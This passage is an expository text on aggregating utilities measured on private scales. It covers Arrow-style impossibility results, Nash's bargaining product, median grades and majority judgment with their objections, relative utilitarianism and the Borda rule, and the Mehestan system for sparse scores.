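If each person also has a separate unit, no rule meets all three conditions. The proof for two people starts with the options (1, 0) and (0, 1), which tie because they contain the same figures in a different order. Changing each person's zero and unit can turn these options into any pair on which the two people disagree, so any such pair must tie. Options a and b therefore tie. An option c worth (11, 2) also ties with b, since the first person prefers c and the second prefers b. Hence a and c tie, although both people prefer c to a.

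Giving up anonymity doesn't help much. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) shows that if each person's utility scale has its own zero, the ranking must still follow a weighted sum of utilities, except perhaps when two weighted sums are equal. Suppose two people both have positive weight, and the first person's gain from some option outweighs the second person's loss. A large enough change in the second person's unit makes the loss outweigh the gain, which reverses the ranking. Since a change of unit must not affect the ranking, only one person can have positive weight, and that person is a dictator.

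This is another form of Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow assumed that a rule can use only each person's ranking of the options. Under independence, utilities on private scales give a rule no more information than rankings, even though they show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A rule that compares two options uses only two numbers per person, and a change of zero and unit can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, utilities of 10 and 6 can become 1 and 0, and so can utilities of 1,000 and 6.

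Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider fuller comparisons between people the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. A shared zero is not enough if its position is arbitrary and each person still has a separate unit. Suppose we divide the second person's figures by 101, add 1 to everyone's figures, multiply the second person's by 101, and subtract 1 from everyone's. The first person's figures are unchanged, but the second person's are 100 higher. The zeros can therefore move separately, and the impossibility returns.

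### A fixed zero and the product

Ranking options by the product of utilities gives the same result whatever unit each person uses, as long as the zero of each scale is fixed. If all utilities are positive, taking logarithms turns a change of unit into a shift. Milnor's argument then applies to the logarithms and leaves their sum as the only possible rule, which gives the same ranking as the product.

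*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, by Marichal and Mesiar, describes the corresponding result for rules that return a number. If every report has its own unit and the rule is continuous, the rule must be a constant times a product of powers of the reports. When the powers are equal and add up to 1, this product is the geometric mean.

It is hard to find a meaningful zero. For bargaining, the economist John Nash used the status quo, which is the outcome if no agreement is reached, and ranked options by the product of people's gains over it. If the status quo in the example is (0, 0), b wins by 24 to 10. Adding 100 to the second person's figures now also raises their status quo to 100, so the gains and the ranking stay the same.

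Nash's rule therefore gives the same ranking when each person's zero and unit are changed separately. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the rule violates independence. Its ranking of a and b also depends on a third option, the status quo. With a status quo of (5, 0), the gains are (5, 1) for a and (1, 4) for b, so a wins because the product of its gains is 5 and b's is 4.

### One relabelling for everyone

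Grades such as "poor", "fair" and "good" have an order but no unit. If everyone uses them in the same way, any increasing relabelling φ of the scale should be harmless as long as it applies to everyone's grades. For a rule that returns a grade, the requirement is

f(φ(x1), ..., φ(xn)) = φ(f(x1, ..., xn))

Translation and homothety are the special cases where φ is a shift or a scaling. The full requirement rules out the average, because its ranking of the two towns' air quality changed when the labels changed.

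What remains, for anonymous rules on a scale without end points, follows from two observations:

1. The result must be one of the reports. Otherwise, some relabelling would leave every report in place and move the result.
2. Any list of n different numbers is a relabelling of any other list in the same order. So if the rule returns the second-lowest report for one such list, it must do so for all of them.

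The rule is therefore an order statistic when all the grades differ. To extend this to lists with repeated grades, Marichal and Mesiar require either that the rule be continuous or that raising a grade never lower the result. Without such a condition, the axioms also allow other rules, such as the mode, which returns the most frequent grade and breaks ties by choosing the lowest. For grades of 1, 3 and 3 it returns 3, but if one of the 3s rises to 4, all three grades are equally frequent and it returns 1.

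The requirement doesn't distinguish between the order statistics, so singling out the median again needs an odd number of reports and equal treatment of the two ends of the scale.

### Median grades and the objections to them

In their 2011 book *Majority Judgment*, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki build a voting system on this reasoning. Voters give every candidate a grade in words, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. Averaging the grades would make the winner depend on the numbers chosen to represent the words.

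This argument needs voters to use the words in the same way. Marichal and Mathonet (1999) state this assumption explicitly in *On Comparison Meaningfulness of Aggregation Functions* and call it commensurability. Without it, we could relabel each voter's grades separately, and a continuous rule whose comparisons stay the same under all such relabellings can depend on at most one voter. Familiar words probably come closer to a common scale than bare numbers do, but a harsh voter's "good" can still be a generous voter's "excellent".

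One could also object that the relabelling requirement is too strong. It treats the grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as equivalent to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000. A voter choosing among five grades probably does not think that the gap between the fourth and fifth is hundreds of times the gap between the third and fourth. If the steps are roughly equal, the average uses information that the median ignores.

A more serious problem is that the median can go against nearly everyone. Suppose 101 voters grade candidates x and y from 0 to 5:

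| Voters | Grade for x | Grade for y |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |

The median grade is 2 for x and 3 for y, so y wins, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer x. Majority rule would choose x, and it is also unaffected by relabelling, since it uses only the order of each voter's grades. Median grades have the advantage of never producing cycles, which majority rule sometimes does, but that does little to justify the result here, because no cycle is possible with only two candidates.

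The winner by median grade can also depend on how harshly or generously a voter grades, even when that voter has no preference between the candidates. Suppose two voters give x grades of 2 and 5 and y grades of 3 and 4, and a third gives both candidates the same grade. If that grade is 1, the medians are 2 for x and 3 for y, so y wins. If it is 9, the medians are 5 for x and 4 for y, so x wins.

d'Aspremont and Gevers consider it unreasonable for such people's utility levels to affect the ranking, and add a condition that rules it out. With this condition, comparisons of levels leave only two rules. Leximin ranks options by the worst-off person and settles ties by the next worst-off, and so on. Leximax does the same from the top. Someone who accepts the condition therefore can't use the relabelling requirement to defend the median.

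### Putting everyone on one scale first

Another approach is to convert the private scales to a common one before aggregating. An outside judge could set the conversion rates, but judges may disagree. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, finds that if the judges compare no more than levels and differences of utility, then under mild conditions the only way to merge their conflicting comparisons is to follow one judge. With ratio scales, the comparisons can instead be merged by raising each judge's to a power and multiplying the results.

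A mechanical conversion avoids the need for a judge. The most common one gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1:

new figure = (old figure − lowest figure) / (highest figure − lowest figure)

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds up the scores. Its ranking of the options stays the same if each person separately changes the zero and unit of their scale, because the rescaling removes both. The rule gives the distance from worst to best the same weight for everyone, so a person who hardly cares which option wins counts as much as someone whose livelihood depends on it.

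The rule escapes Arrow's theorem by violating independence. With only a and b available, each person gives one option 1 and the other 0, so the options tie. Adding a third option that both people consider the worst can break the tie either way:

| Third option | New figures for a | New figures for b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0.25) | (0.6, 1) | b, 1.6 to 1.25 |
| (5, −20) | (1, 0.875) | (0.2, 1) | a, 1.875 to 1.2 |

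Arrow made this objection himself. d'Aspremont and Gevers reply that it is much weaker if the list of options always includes the worst outcome each person can imagine. That would stop anyone from changing the scale by proposing a hopeless option, but it might be hard to find out what each person's worst imaginable outcome is.

The Borda rule, a cruder conversion, gives each person's worst option 0 points, the next 1, the next 2, and so on, then adds up the points for each option. Roberts interprets it as the best guess of someone who wants to maximise total utility but knows only the rankings. Without further information, one step in a ranking is as likely to be large as any other.

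### Mehestan, a system for sparse scores

Converting each person's scores separately works badly when people score different options. Allouah and colleagues designed the resilient median and average, described earlier, as parts of Mehestan, a voting system for this situation. In Mehestan, each voter's scores have a private zero and unit.

They give an example with four items whose true values are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score the first three items as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. All the voters agree about the items and differ only in their scales. Rescaling each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.333 and 1 for the first group and 0, 0.667 and 1 for the second. The average scores of the four items are then 0, 0.167, 0.833 and 1. The middle gap is four times as large as each outer gap, although it is twice as large in the true values.

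The cause is that 0 and 1 refer to different items for different voters. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method that converts each voter's scores without looking at the other voters' can always recover preferences that everyone shares. Mehestan therefore compares voters with one another:

1. It first converts each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. It adjusts the units. When two voters have scored the same items, the ratio of the gaps between their scores serves as one voter's vote on the other's unit. The resilient average combines these votes. In the example, both groups have a gap of 0.667 between the two middle items, so the units stay as they are.
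3. It adjusts the zeros in the same way. The first group's scores for the middle items are 0.333 higher than the second group's, so the first group's scores move down by 0.167 and the second group's move up by 0.167.
4. It takes the resilient median of the adjusted scores for each item. The two groups now agree on the middle items, and the four results are −0.167, 0.167, 0.833 and 1.167. The middle gap is twice as large as the outer ones, as it should be.

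The whole system keeps the limit L on any one voter's effect. The limit matters more here than for a single item, because a malicious voter could otherwise distort other people's scales as well as the scores.

The protection has a price in participation. The theorem guarantees that Mehestan recovers shared preferences if every item has more than

(8/L) × (largest difference between true values / smallest non-zero difference)²

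scores. In the example, this is 8 × 4²/L = 128/L, or 1,280 scores per item for L = 0.1.

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on artificial data with 150 voters and 300 items, and measured how well the results correlated with the true values. Without malicious voters, Mehestan recovered the values once voters had scored enough items. The median of separately converted scores did not recover them, even when voters scored more items, and the median of the raw scores did badly throughout. When scores were very sparse, separate conversion did better than Mehestan because too few voters had scored the same items. With malicious voters, setting L to 0.1 worked much better than setting no limit.

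In these tests, all the honest voters had the same preferences and differed only in how they expressed them. Real voters also have different preferences. If one voter puts a gap of 2 between two films and another puts a gap of 4, the second may use larger numbers or may really think the films differ more. Mehestan treats at least part of such a difference as a difference in scale.

Agreement between voters would not prove that their scales are comparable. Narens and Luce (1983) describe mechanisms by which two people can come to agree completely about whose preference is stronger, even though their utilities have no true common scale.
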